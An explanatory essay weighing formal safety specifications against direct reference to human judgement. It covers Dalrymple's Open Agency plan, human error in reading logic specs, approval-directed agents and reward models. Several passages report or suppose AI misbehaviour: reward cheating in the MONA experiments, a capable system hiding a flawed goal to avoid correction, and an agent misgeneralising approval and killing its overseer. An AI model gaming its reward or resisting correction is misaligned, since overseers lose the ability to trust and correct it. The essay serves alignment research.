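# Using human judgement directly instead of a formal specification of values

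## The question and the terms it uses

Anyone who builds an AI system needs a standard for telling good results from bad ones. One option is a formal specification, which defines acceptable outcomes or behaviours in mathematics or logic, precisely enough for a machine to check them. Engineers routinely write these for narrow machines, for instance to guarantee that a drone stays inside a safe region. The other option is to refer directly to human judgement, defining what the system should do by what people judge to be good, without first formalising their values. The choice is hardest for systems in open-ended settings, where "good" and "harmful" have no agreed formula.

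A short exchange from December 2022 sets out the dispute. It took place in the comments under *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a post by David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad online. Dalrymple is a software engineer who later launched a research programme called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). His post, which he has since called largely outdated, sketched a plan in which people and AI services build a mathematical model of the world and express people's wishes in the language of that model. Software then searches for a course of action and tries to prove, before anyone deploys it, that it meets those wishes.

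The challenge to this plan starts from the fact that nobody carries a formal specification of their wants around in their head. When someone presents one, people can gain confidence in it only through some informal process, such as reading it, imagining cases and talking it over. Specifications also tend to be long, and people are bad at evaluating formal statements of even a few hundred lines. So why not "cut out the middleman" and refer directly to the informal processes by which people decide whether a plan will lead to good things? (Dalrymple had promised to fill the comment section with FAQ-style questions and answers, so he may have put this one to himself.)

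Dalrymple replied that those informal processes are "buggy and inconsistent" across people, within one person, and across scenarios that should be equivalent. He wanted a modest formal condition, which he called Q, that would limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a baseline of good ones. He cited law as a precedent, crediting it with much of the historical reduction in bad things because it draws increasingly formal lines around them. He did not offer a complete theory of human values, and he explicitly set aside coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further.

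Dalrymple did not dispute the challenge's opening premise. If nobody has a specification in their head, somebody has to judge whether the written one is right, and his plan gives people that job. So both positions rely on human judgement. They differ over where to use it, and over whether it helps to have a written specification between the judge and the machine.

### A robot that tidies a room

Suppose a household robot has to tidy a living room without harming anyone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses a similar robot as one of its examples, and most of the terms used here come from the paper's framework. The framework's three parts are a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

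The world model is a mathematical description of how the robot's actions affect its surroundings. Formally it is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where S is the set of possible states of the room, A the robot's possible actions and O its possible observations. Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. Given a state and an action, then, the function returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the robot's sensors register. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the odds. They might know that a toddler sometimes runs across the room and have no good estimate of how often. Without any world model, a specification can cover only inputs and outputs, such as how fast the arm moves when a sensor detects a person. With one, it can cover what happens to the person.

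The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the robot's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. For the tidying robot, this could be the lowest probability, across all the distributions in the world model, that an hour's work injures nobody. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the robot passes if the result lies in a permitted range, say above 0.999999. Dalrymple and colleagues cap the number at 1 to make it possible to satisfy a specification completely, because that relieves optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a system searches for options that score well.

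This still leaves "injures" undefined. The same paper sketches a definition of harm that uses a causal model, a diagram of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Each outcome gets a utility from 0 to 1, and the situation gets a default utility, the level that counts as normal. An event causes harm if the resulting outcome falls below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose the robot leaves a toy box on the stairs and a resident trips. If tripping has utility 0.4, walking down safely has 0.9 and the default is 0.8, then leaving the box there instead of on a shelf was harmful. If the default were 0.3, the same fall would not count as harm. Someone has to choose these numbers, and the definition doesn't specify how. The paper presents it as a starting point.

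Under direct reference, the household would skip this work, and a resident would give a verdict on what the robot has done or is about to do. The judge is the person, group or model whose verdicts the robot follows, and the evaluation process is whatever the judge does to reach a verdict, from a quick glance to a long family discussion. Either can vary without the other. A resident who approves the room at a glance might reject it after five minutes' thought, and two residents who each think for five minutes might disagree.

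The two options are less distinct than they appear in the 2022 exchange. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to mention things nobody observes, and one of their examples is how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. An engineer could therefore write "the probability that three thoughtful residents would approve is at least 0.99". This is written as a formal specification but still relies on direct reference to human judgement, since nobody has written down what the residents value. It also requires a world model good enough to predict their verdicts.

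### Eight levels of specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* arranges ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7. The robot examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| Level | What sets the standard | The tidying robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The robot does whatever its training produced |
| 1 | A pool of human judges, going by high-level intuitions and preferences | Residents watch it work and say whether it seems safe |
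| 2 | Rules in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Tidy up and don't hurt anyone", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | The arm stays below a set speed within a metre of any moving object |
| 4 | A logical formula that relies on uninterpreted neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states | A limit on forceful contact with a person, where a network decides what counts as a person |
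| 5 | A specification made of parts that AI writes and people audit | Definitions of "person", "fall" and "injury" that AI drafts and engineers check one by one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety, at great effort | A full definition of physical harm in the home |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | All of the above, plus which old letters to keep and how tidy is tidy enough |

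Plain direct reference is level 1, though it comes close to level 2 when the judge is a model that applies rules people wrote. A full formal account of human values is level 7. Property Q is harder to place because Dalrymple described it before the scale appeared. He expected Q to combine many properties, and in his 2022 plan AI services help people put their wishes into formal language. That looks most like level 5, or level 6 if people wrote all of it themselves. Q would be level 3 if it were only a few easily stated prohibitions.

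The ranking is the paper's own and orders the approaches by how much safety each would give if someone implemented it successfully, regardless of how likely success is. Level 7 therefore comes top although nobody knows how to write such a specification, and a ranking by what a developer could use next year would look very different. The paper also argues for formal guarantees, which a pool of judges relying on intuition cannot supply. None of this makes the scale wrong, but a low position on it is weak evidence that direct reference works badly in practice.

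The order of levels 1 and 2 is the most debatable part. A written rule has the advantage of staying the same from one case to the next, while the intuitions of a pool of people shift. But a language model learns what "hurt" means largely from human writing, so it can pick up people's confusions and add errors of its own.

### Judging once or judging every time

People have work to do at nearly every level of this scale, but the levels differ in when people make judgements. For example, somebody picks the speed limit at level 3 and audits the definitions at level 5. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the acceptable amount of risk should ideally be decided through collective deliberation.

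People exercise judgement at design time when they write and check a specification, which the machine then applies without asking anyone. For example, the household and the manufacturer settle the robot's speed limit and the definition of harm before anyone switches it on. People exercise judgement at run time when the system consults them as it acts. The robot holds up a vase and asks about it, or sends each proposed action to a judge who can refuse it. Many systems combine the two. Commonly, people rate a sample of outputs during training, and developers use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate new outputs.

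Mathematics is the clearest case of design-time judgement. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) describes how work is divided between people and software in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the theorem is short. If someone writes both in Lean, the software checks the proof and a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) argues that benchmarks in which judges grade proofs written in ordinary language therefore measure the part that Lean does automatically and skip the part that needs a judge, which is whether this is the right theorem. A household robot is a much harder case because a family may not agree on what counts as tidy, whereas mathematicians mostly agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem states.

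Dalrymple's own plan relies heavily on people at design time. Some of his AI services would look for courses of events that satisfy the current specification but that people would strongly disapprove of, so that people can find gaps in it. Before deployment, stakeholders would receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide on the policy by something like a weighted majority vote. He compares the approach to keeping a human in the loop, except in the innermost loops of real-time action, such as the robot's individual arm movements.

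The successor programme has kept this division. Nora Ammann now directs it, with Dalrymple as technical advisor, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page it now concentrates on verification tools and cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must then audit carefully. Her thesis also includes monitoring at run time, but the monitor checks whether observations fit the world model. It would raise an alarm if the toddler behaved in a way the modellers had ruled out, but it would not check whether anyone likes the state of the living room.

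Dalrymple's complaint about inconsistency applies differently to the two arrangements. If a resident objects to a toy box on the stairs on Monday and lets it pass on Tuesday, a robot that asks her every time will change its behaviour with her mood. A robot following a specification she approved on Monday will keep boxes off the stairs all week, but if she approved it on Tuesday, the robot will leave them there until someone revises the rule. People who judge at design time can take longer, consult each other and look for counterexamples, but they have to imagine cases in advance. A run-time judge can see the room and the toddler in it.

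### Outcomes and plans

The question in 2022 was about how people evaluate whether a plan will lead to good things. Dalrymple's reply first discussed how people evaluate outcomes, then added "Let alone asking humans to evaluate plans!" He was treating outcomes as easier to evaluate than plans, and claiming that people are unreliable at evaluating even outcomes.

An outcome is a state of affairs, such as the floor being clear, the lamp intact and the child still asleep. A plan covers everything the robot would do to reach that outcome, including what it would do if the lamp wobbled or the child woke up. Judging a plan therefore requires predicting what will follow and deciding whether that is good, and a mistake in either step makes the judgement unreliable. A chatbot's advice raises the same difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend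 on many facts about the world that do not appear in the advice.

A world model can do the predicting, so that the judge evaluates simulated courses of events instead of working out what a list of motor commands will do. This helps only if people can trust the world model, and Dalrymple thinks they can probably come to understand world models in a way they cannot understand policies. His example is the board game Go, a simple world in which the best play is far beyond human understanding. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument from chess, though they treat it as an empirical question in each domain whether an interpretable world model or an interpretable policy is easier to build.

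A judge could also wait and see what happens, which removes the need for prediction. This works for a badly stacked bookshelf, which the robot can restack, but not for a harm that nobody can undo. To avoid irreversible harm, direct reference needs a world model as much as a formal specification does, or else the judge must evaluate the plan and predict its outcome unaided.

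## Why a formal specification also depends on human judgement

The case for cutting out the middleman is easier to assess when its steps stand one by one:

1. People do not store their values as formulas.
2. A proof shows only that a system meets its specification.
3. People can decide only informally whether the specification is right.
4. People check long formal statements badly.
5. So the specification adds nothing, and the system should go by people's informal judgement directly.

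The point about proofs is the best established. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which examines defects in test problems for theorem-proving AI, describes it as long known to software engineers and notes that errors in a specification can be as dangerous as bugs in the program. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes AI agents that translated 20 mathematical papers into Lean, the proof-checking language mentioned earlier. Human experts compared 494 of the translated statements with the originals and judged 473 faithful. The other 21 differed from the originals, even though Lean had accepted every project containing them with no gaps in the proofs. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 14 errors in a set of formal program specifications. A human reviewer noticed nine of them only after somebody had completed a proof against the wrong statement, and missed two others, which were found only when a proof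 attempt failed.

So if a proof is the reason for trusting a system, we cannot be more confident in the system than we are in the judgement that its specification is right.

The conclusion that a specification adds nothing follows only if people judge plans or outcomes directly at least as well as they judge specifications, and they might be bad at both. A specification also lets one verdict cover many cases. When a resident approves the rule "the arm stops whenever a child is within a metre", a proof extends her verdict to every movement the world model allows. If she judged movements herself, she would have to give thousands of verdicts or leave most movements unjudged. But a proof extends a mistaken approval just as far, so it matters a great deal how badly people check specifications.

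### How people misread short formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), a small language for stating how a system should behave over time. Engineers have long used LTL to verify software and now also use it to plan what robots do. It treats a run of the system as a sequence of states, and its operators include "always", "eventually", "until" and "after" (meaning "in the next state"). The project began when two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

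One question asked participants to put this formula into English, where Red means that a red light is on:

Red => after(after(after(Red)))

The formula means that if the light is on in the first state, it is on in the fourth. A common wrong answer was that *whenever* the light is on, it is on again three states later, but the formula would need an "always" in front to mean that. A light that is on only in the first and fourth states satisfies the formula but not the misreading. Four of the 29 researchers in the study made this kind of mistake here, although each of them saw only some of the questions.

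The same slip could be serious for the household robot. Suppose an engineer writes

ChildNear => after(ArmStopped)

and the residents take it as a promise that the arm will stop whenever a child comes near. It covers only the moment when the robot starts up. The robot could hit a child who walks in a minute later, and the verifier would correctly report that it had met its specification.

People also misread "until". In LTL, "Quiet until ChildAwake" requires the child to wake up eventually, so a robot that always stayed quiet would still fail the specification if the child never woke. Half of the 57 students in one round of the study missed this requirement, as did nine of the 11 in another.

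Overall, students got 23% to 24% of the translations from LTL into English wrong, and researchers with prior exposure to LTL got 15% wrong. Writing LTL was harder than reading it. Students got 47% of the translations from English into LTL wrong, and researchers got 28% wrong. The middleman argument covers only the difficulty of checking specifications, but somebody also has to write them. These rates probably overstate how often people go wrong in ordinary work, because Greenman and colleagues picked questions that had produced many misconceptions in an earlier round, and participants had no solver to test their formulas. But the formulas were also tiny, and longer ones would probably produce more errors.

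Some of the errors came from the notation, and the language's designers could reduce those. "After" joins two clauses in English but takes only one in the version of LTL that the students used. The name "next_state" seemed to cause less confusion. The maintainers of Alloy, a modelling tool, also agreed to change a spacing rule that had turned some mistaken formulas into valid ones with a different meaning.

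### Deciding whether the rules are good enough

A person can translate a formula correctly and still not see what it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if a set of rules will produce the result they want. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical quantities and time limits to operators like those of LTL. Their 62 participants saw starting positions in a grid version of capture the flag, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players. Participants also saw rules that constrained the blue team's plans, and had to say whether those rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or ruled out every plan.

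Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for guessing evenly among the three answers. Participants also tended towards approval, which is the worse bias for a safety check. They were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all the plans.

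Neither replacing the symbols with English text nor drawing the rules as a decision tree made a significant difference, though participants preferred the text. The 49 who were unfamiliar with formal methods were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who were familiar scored somewhat better, but they were about equally confident either way. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as interpretable by humans, and found that none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

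Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, a follow-up with Siu among its authors, tried to help people by making them work through examples. In their game, blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. A simple specification that guarantees a win would be

G[0,30](distance to red > 1) ∧ F[0,30](at the goal),

where G means "at every step" in the interval and F means "at some step". If the second 30 became 40, the rules would allow blue to arrive at step 35 and lose. The specifications in the experiment were longer than this, at 43 to 97 symbols.

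Two of the three groups had to draw paths before answering. They had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules to approve them, or one losing path that obeyed the rules to reject them. For one of these groups, software checked whether the paths obeyed the rules. Mean accuracy across the experiment was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62%, and the groups that drew paths scored 66% and 67%. The difference was not significant, even though the groups that drew paths spent about twice as long. With roughly 15 people per group in the analysis, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

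Hurley's participants chose between two answers and would have scored 50% by guessing, so 65% doesn't show an improvement on 45%. The bias towards approval did not clearly reappear, so I give it less weight than the low accuracy.

The paths participants drew are perhaps more informative than the scores. When the rules were bad, participants who wrongly approved them were more likely than those who rejected them to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They understood the constraints well enough to follow them but still reached the wrong conclusion, because three winning paths can't show that no losing path exists. One participant instead imagined a "suicidal" robot that wanted to get caught and asked whether the rules would stop it.

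Unfamiliar notation can't explain all of this. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on postconditions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's output. Language models wrote the postconditions, and half of those in the study were wrong. Programmers recognised 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. In one example, the function returned the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The faulty postcondition rejected the right answer whenever a shared element appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of those who saw it marked it as wrong. Programming experience did not predict who did well.

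In all three experiments on checking, the researchers told participants what the goal was. Someone checking a household robot's specification would have a harder task in that respect, because they would also have to decide what counts as an injury. But a real checker could have colleagues, software and more than an hour, which would make the task easier. The researchers also didn't ask the same participants to judge plans without a specification, which is the comparison the middleman argument depends on. People can tell whether blue won a game of capture the flag by watching it, but the rules allow too many possible games for anyone to watch them all.

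### Compact concepts and code review

Dalrymple expected people to struggle with formal descriptions and gave three grounds for hope: natural abstractions, code review and AI assistants.

Natural abstractions are high-level concepts that very different learners would converge on because they reflect real structure in the world. If the concepts that matter for safety are natural abstractions, Dalrymple thinks the best formal versions of them "could be shockingly compact". That would answer the complaint that specifications run to hundreds of lines. But participants made mistakes even with one-line formulas. Neither STL experiment found that complexity significantly predicted accuracy, although both covered too narrow a range to show much about a specification of several hundred lines. In most of these examples, people understood the concepts, such as a red light, and the errors came from the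 logic that connected them, such as a missing "always". A rule that used a compact definition of injury could have the same defect. Compactness would still help by letting more people spend longer on each line.

Code review has a better record. Dalrymple points to Google's codebase, which he describes as highly reliable and several billion lines long, with at least three reviewers for every line. An experiment that tests people individually is a poor model of that process. If each reviewer independently caught 49% of faulty specifications, all three would miss about 13% (0.51 cubed). This estimate is too optimistic, because some errors fool nearly everyone. Only 10% of programmers caught the faulty postcondition, so three independent reviewers would miss it 73% of the time.

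How reviewers work probably matters as much as how many there are. The reviewer in *AuXSpec* could record an error only with a test case that exposed it and a corrected version that passed the existing tests. The reviewer found 12 of the 14 known errors, though there may be others that nobody has found. Unlike Google's engineers, who run their code all day and repair what breaks, people who write a specification to prevent an irreversible harm can't wait for it to fail. They have to rely more heavily on simulation and on deliberate searches for bad outcomes that the rules permit.

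### AI assistants and the formalisation of intent

Dalrymple had hopes for AI assistants, but he warned that reading a language model's output cannot replace understanding the formal statement, because such outputs are often untruthful. A research field has since developed around having models write the formal statements themselves. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls this translation of informal wishes into checkable specifications a grand challenge for software. His opening example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, and another might want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. A formal specification determines which result the program must produce, but somebody has to choose the specification, and Lahiri accepts that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

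Models are becoming competent at writing formal specifications. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), an automatic check accepted model-written specifications for 36.0% of a benchmark's problems and human-written ones for 30.5%. Checking the specifications is still the difficult part. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that having a fallible model formalise a user's intent "only relocates the trust problem". It proposes having a model formalise the same request separately in two languages and accepting the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This should catch many accidental slips, but not a misunderstanding of the request that the model repeats in both languages, and the paper notes that errors in model-generated work are often correlated.

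Lahiri favours testing specifications against concrete cases. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts all the correct outputs, and complete to the extent that it rejects wrong outputs made by altering the correct ones. He applies this to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Similarly, a tidying robot could satisfy the rule that everything on the shelf must belong there by leaving the shelf empty and all the books on the floor.

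These tests work only because someone has already judged which outputs are correct. Human judgement therefore serves as a check on the formal specification, and it does so in a way that suits people, who judge single concrete cases. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to build, collects such judgements by generating several candidate programs, finding an input on which they disagree, and asking the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. However, the study was small, used simple functions and measured how well people judged code, which is not quite the same as judging specifications.

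Explanations in plain English have done less well. Kaufman and Murali added a descriptive comment to most of their postconditions and left the rest without one. The comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exactly right. Comments that omitted one of the postcondition's requirements lowered accuracy compared with exact comments and raised confidence compared with no comment. This is close to what Dalrymple feared, and it happened without any deception by the model.

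Results for AI judges are mixed. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined two systems that translate mathematics into Lean. An automatic judge passed about 97% of one system's statements, while human checkers passed 60% to 70%. More recent models may do better. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agents reviewed 69 formal statements that other automatic judges had rejected, and agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 79.7% of them. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75%. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.27.

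Dalrymple objected to informal judgement because it varies from person to person, but the experts' judgements also varied when they checked whether a formal statement of mathematics matched a sentence in English. The 69 statements were probably harder than average, since judges had already rejected them. Still, writing a specification moves much of the inconsistency he complained about to the stage at which people check the specification.

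The more promising assistants give people something specific to check. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalises economics research in Lean, shows the reviewer the original statement, the Lean version and an AI translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics. The model makes this translation without seeing the original paper, so it can't just repeat the paper's intended meaning, and the reviewer can look for errors where the versions differ. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show people edge cases that obey the rules but go against their intent. Dalrymple's plan already included AI services for this purpose. I know of no experiment that has tested the idea on a safety specification for a robot.

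### A text that people can correct

Even with imperfect checking, people can argue about a written specification before a machine acts on it. In *Beyond Compilation*, most of the human reviewers accepted a statement that lacked the condition a ≤ b. The AI review flagged it, and Lean confirmed that the statement was false without the condition. Because the statement was written down and could be tested, anyone could verify that the majority was wrong. When a resident feels that the living room looks safe, there is no comparable way to show her that she has missed something.

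A household that uses human judgement directly could record its verdicts and check them for contradictions, but past verdicts don't settle what the judge will decide next time. *Agents as Software* (2026) makes a similarly modest case for writing specifications for AI agents. It accepts that agents will remain probabilistic and aims to make their behaviour "more explicit, inspectable, and governable".

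Corrections to a specification can also be small. The common-elements specification needed a two-way arrow instead of a one-way arrow, so that every shared element had to appear in the result. The rule about the child and the robot's arm needs the word "always". A resident may well overlook that, but if a neighbour, an engineer or a piece of software finds the gap before the robot is switched on, adding the word fixes the rule for every child who walks in later.

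## Ways to make an AI system refer to human judgement

The main attraction of referring directly to human judgement is that it covers cases no rule-writer foresaw. Adding "always" to the rule about the arm protects every child, but not a grandmother asleep in a chair, because whoever wrote the rule was thinking about children. A resident who sees the arm swinging towards the grandmother knows at once that it should stop, and a robot that correctly predicts the resident's judgement will stop too.

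People can also recognise many good results that they couldn't define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback. It is unclear how to write a formula for a good backflip in terms of joint angles and speeds, but a person can watch two attempts and say which is closer to one.

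This advantage is greatest when people can see what matters. A one- or two-second clip shows most of a backflip, but a photograph of a tidy living room doesn't show that somebody will trip over the toy box tomorrow. People's answers in unforeseen cases may also be wrong. How well the approach works depends largely on how developers turn human judgements into behaviour. They can have a system predict how an overseer would rate each action, train a reward model on people's comparisons, or write rules in ordinary language for a model to apply.

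### Predicting what an overseer would approve

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014 as an alternative to giving an AI system a goal. His essay, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

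Arthur, the AI agent, predicts how Hugh, the human overseer, would rate its actions, so Hugh usually doesn't have to rate anything and can oversee many agents. Arthur can also predict the rating Hugh would give if he had computers, assistants and hours to consider a choice that Arthur makes in a second.

Christiano thought this was safer than giving the system a goal, mainly because the designers' mistakes would be easier to notice and correct. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do mediocre work and somebody will notice. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error, since people who discovered it might change the goal. An approval-directed agent also doesn't commit its designers to a theory of value or of rational choice. If they got something wrong, Hugh can approve of changing it. If Hugh tells Arthur to switch off and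 would disapprove of resistance, Arthur switches off, even if it predicts that it could serve him better by continuing.

A later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, adds that actions are easier to judge than outcomes. A person would have to become far wiser than anyone alive to say how good an entire future is, since it might span billions of years. But they need to know only what the system knows to judge its actions well enough to guide it. Suppose Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh can judge Arthur's choice by working out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given Arthur's evidence, without finding out where it actually is.

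Dalrymple treated plans as harder to judge than outcomes, which seems to contradict Christiano, but the two had different outcomes in mind. A resident can judge a tidied room more easily than a list of motor commands, but a plan to ask before moving the vase is easier for her to judge than the next thousand years. Christiano's argument is strongest for systems whose actions have very long-lasting or widespread effects, and weak for a household robot.

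The ratings also need to reflect how bad each result would be. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under his car, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 0 to a collapse, 1 to a safe crossing and 0.995 to a detour, Arthur takes the detour, because 0.995 is more than 0.99. But to choose these ratings, Hugh has to decide how a small delay compares with a small chance of death, which is much the same decision that the author of a formal specification faces.

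### Objections to approval-directed agents

Christiano concedes most readily that this approach limits an agent's capability. An approval-directed agent acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so it cannot play a brilliant chess move that Hugh would think was a blunder. In a further essay on Arbital, he writes that such agents have only as much foresight as their users. He hopes that people will keep up by using other such agents as advisers, and perhaps by taking days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds.

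In the comments there, Christiano reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that Arthur could learn the wrong generalisation from Hugh's ratings. Arthur might conclude that Hugh approves of whatever maximises expected utility, then calculate utility slightly wrongly and kill Hugh. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a human would approve. He accepted that it might seem so only because we are humans predicting other humans.

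Ryan Carey's objection, in the same comments, applies even without such a gross mistake. Christiano had argued that a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours surrounds the right one, so a roughly correct model of human preferences would suffice. Carey answered that this may be true of actions people would ordinarily take, but Arthur searches for the highest rating. If the predictor badly overrates one action in a million and Arthur considers ten million, about ten will be badly overrated, and those will tend to get the highest ratings. Christiano raises a related problem for agents that learn from real ratings: their proposals may come to distort the judgement of anyone who reads them.

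Christiano thought the most important question to follow up was whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goals inside it. For example, Arthur might pursue information about Hugh as a goal because the information improves its predictions. Christiano proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well, so that Arthur performs a calculation only if Hugh would approve of it. He left open whether this would work in practice.

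*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests a training method of the same name and cites Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar aim. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, and gives an early step credit for rewards that come later. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. In three small test environments, ordinary training produced multi-step ways of cheating the reward, and MONA did not. The cheating returned in one of them when approval came from simulating what would happen next instead of from an overseer's expectations.

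MONA doesn't stop a system from winning approval with a single misleading step, and it gives up good strategies that overseers can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time. They also gave the overseer perfect or near-perfect foresight in some tests, whereas a real Arthur would have to learn to predict Hugh. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned approval in the simplest of the three environments, where an agent should push one box into a hole and leave the camera alone. In the best run with learned approval, the agent never cheated, but it did the job only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Heath trained it for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million in the original, so the low success rate may be due to too little training.

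### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual way to predict people's ratings is to train a reward model on comparisons. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot. They took three to five seconds to pick the better clip, or to say that the two were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. The reward model, a neural network, learned to score clips in line with these judgements, and the robot learned to behave in ways that scored well. The contractors then compared clips of its new behaviour. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Chatbot developers use the same method, with pairs of answers to a prompt in place of clips.

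The input is a pile of comparisons, and the output is a function that gives a score to anything of the same type, including things nobody has compared. The link between the two is usually the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of A and B. Only the gap between them matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

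Suppose A is locking the toys in a cupboard, B is leaving them on an open shelf, and 75% of verdicts favour A. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. For a single pair, that means the gap at which the formula gives 0.75:

0.75 = 1/(1 + exp(−gap))

exp(−gap) = 1/3

gap = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

The gap shrinks as the verdicts contradict each other more. A 99% majority would give a gap of 4.60, a 60% majority a gap of 0.41, and an even split a gap of zero.

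But verdicts can contradict each other for very different reasons. Here are three ways to get 75 verdicts out of 100 for the cupboard:

- One resident has little preference either way. Asked 100 times, she picks the cupboard 75 times.
- A hundred people all clearly prefer the cupboard, but half of them are tired and click at random. The careful half gives it 50 votes and the tired half about 25.
- Seventy-five parents of toddlers are certain that the cupboard is better, and 25 people without children are certain that the shelf is.

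The gap is 1.10 in all three cases, although the robot should behave differently in each. If the resident is undecided, the robot can use either place. If the split comes from tired clicking, it should lock the toys away. If households disagree, it should find out whether a toddler lives in the home. The robot can't choose between these responses from the score alone, because the formula gives doubt, noise and disagreement the same number.

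### What happens to the noise

Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, to allow for people's careless mistakes. If a share n of the answers is random, half of those go to A by chance, and the expected share for A becomes (1 − n) × P + n/2, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability. The table shows the gap implied by the same 75% majority under different assumptions.

| Assumed share of random answers | Score gap implied by 75% for A |
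|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 1.25 |
| 30% | 1.79 |
| 50% | No finite value |

In the last row, everyone who answered seriously must have preferred A, so no gap is large enough. The 75% figure is compatible with every row, so developers need other evidence to choose between them, such as the answers the same people give when asked again.

Noise often doesn't explain the whole split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the sources of disagreement in human-labelled preference data into ten categories. Most disagreements came from factors such as an underspecified task or a difference in style between the responses. In the toy example, "Which is tidier?" is underspecified if nobody has said whether a toddler lives there.

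One remedy is to give each option a spread as well as a score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which an option's value varies around a mean r with standard deviation s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone cannot determine both the means and the spreads, because multiplying all of them by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. For example, a 75% majority fits means 0.95 apart with spreads of 1 as well as it fits means 1.91 apart with spreads of 2.

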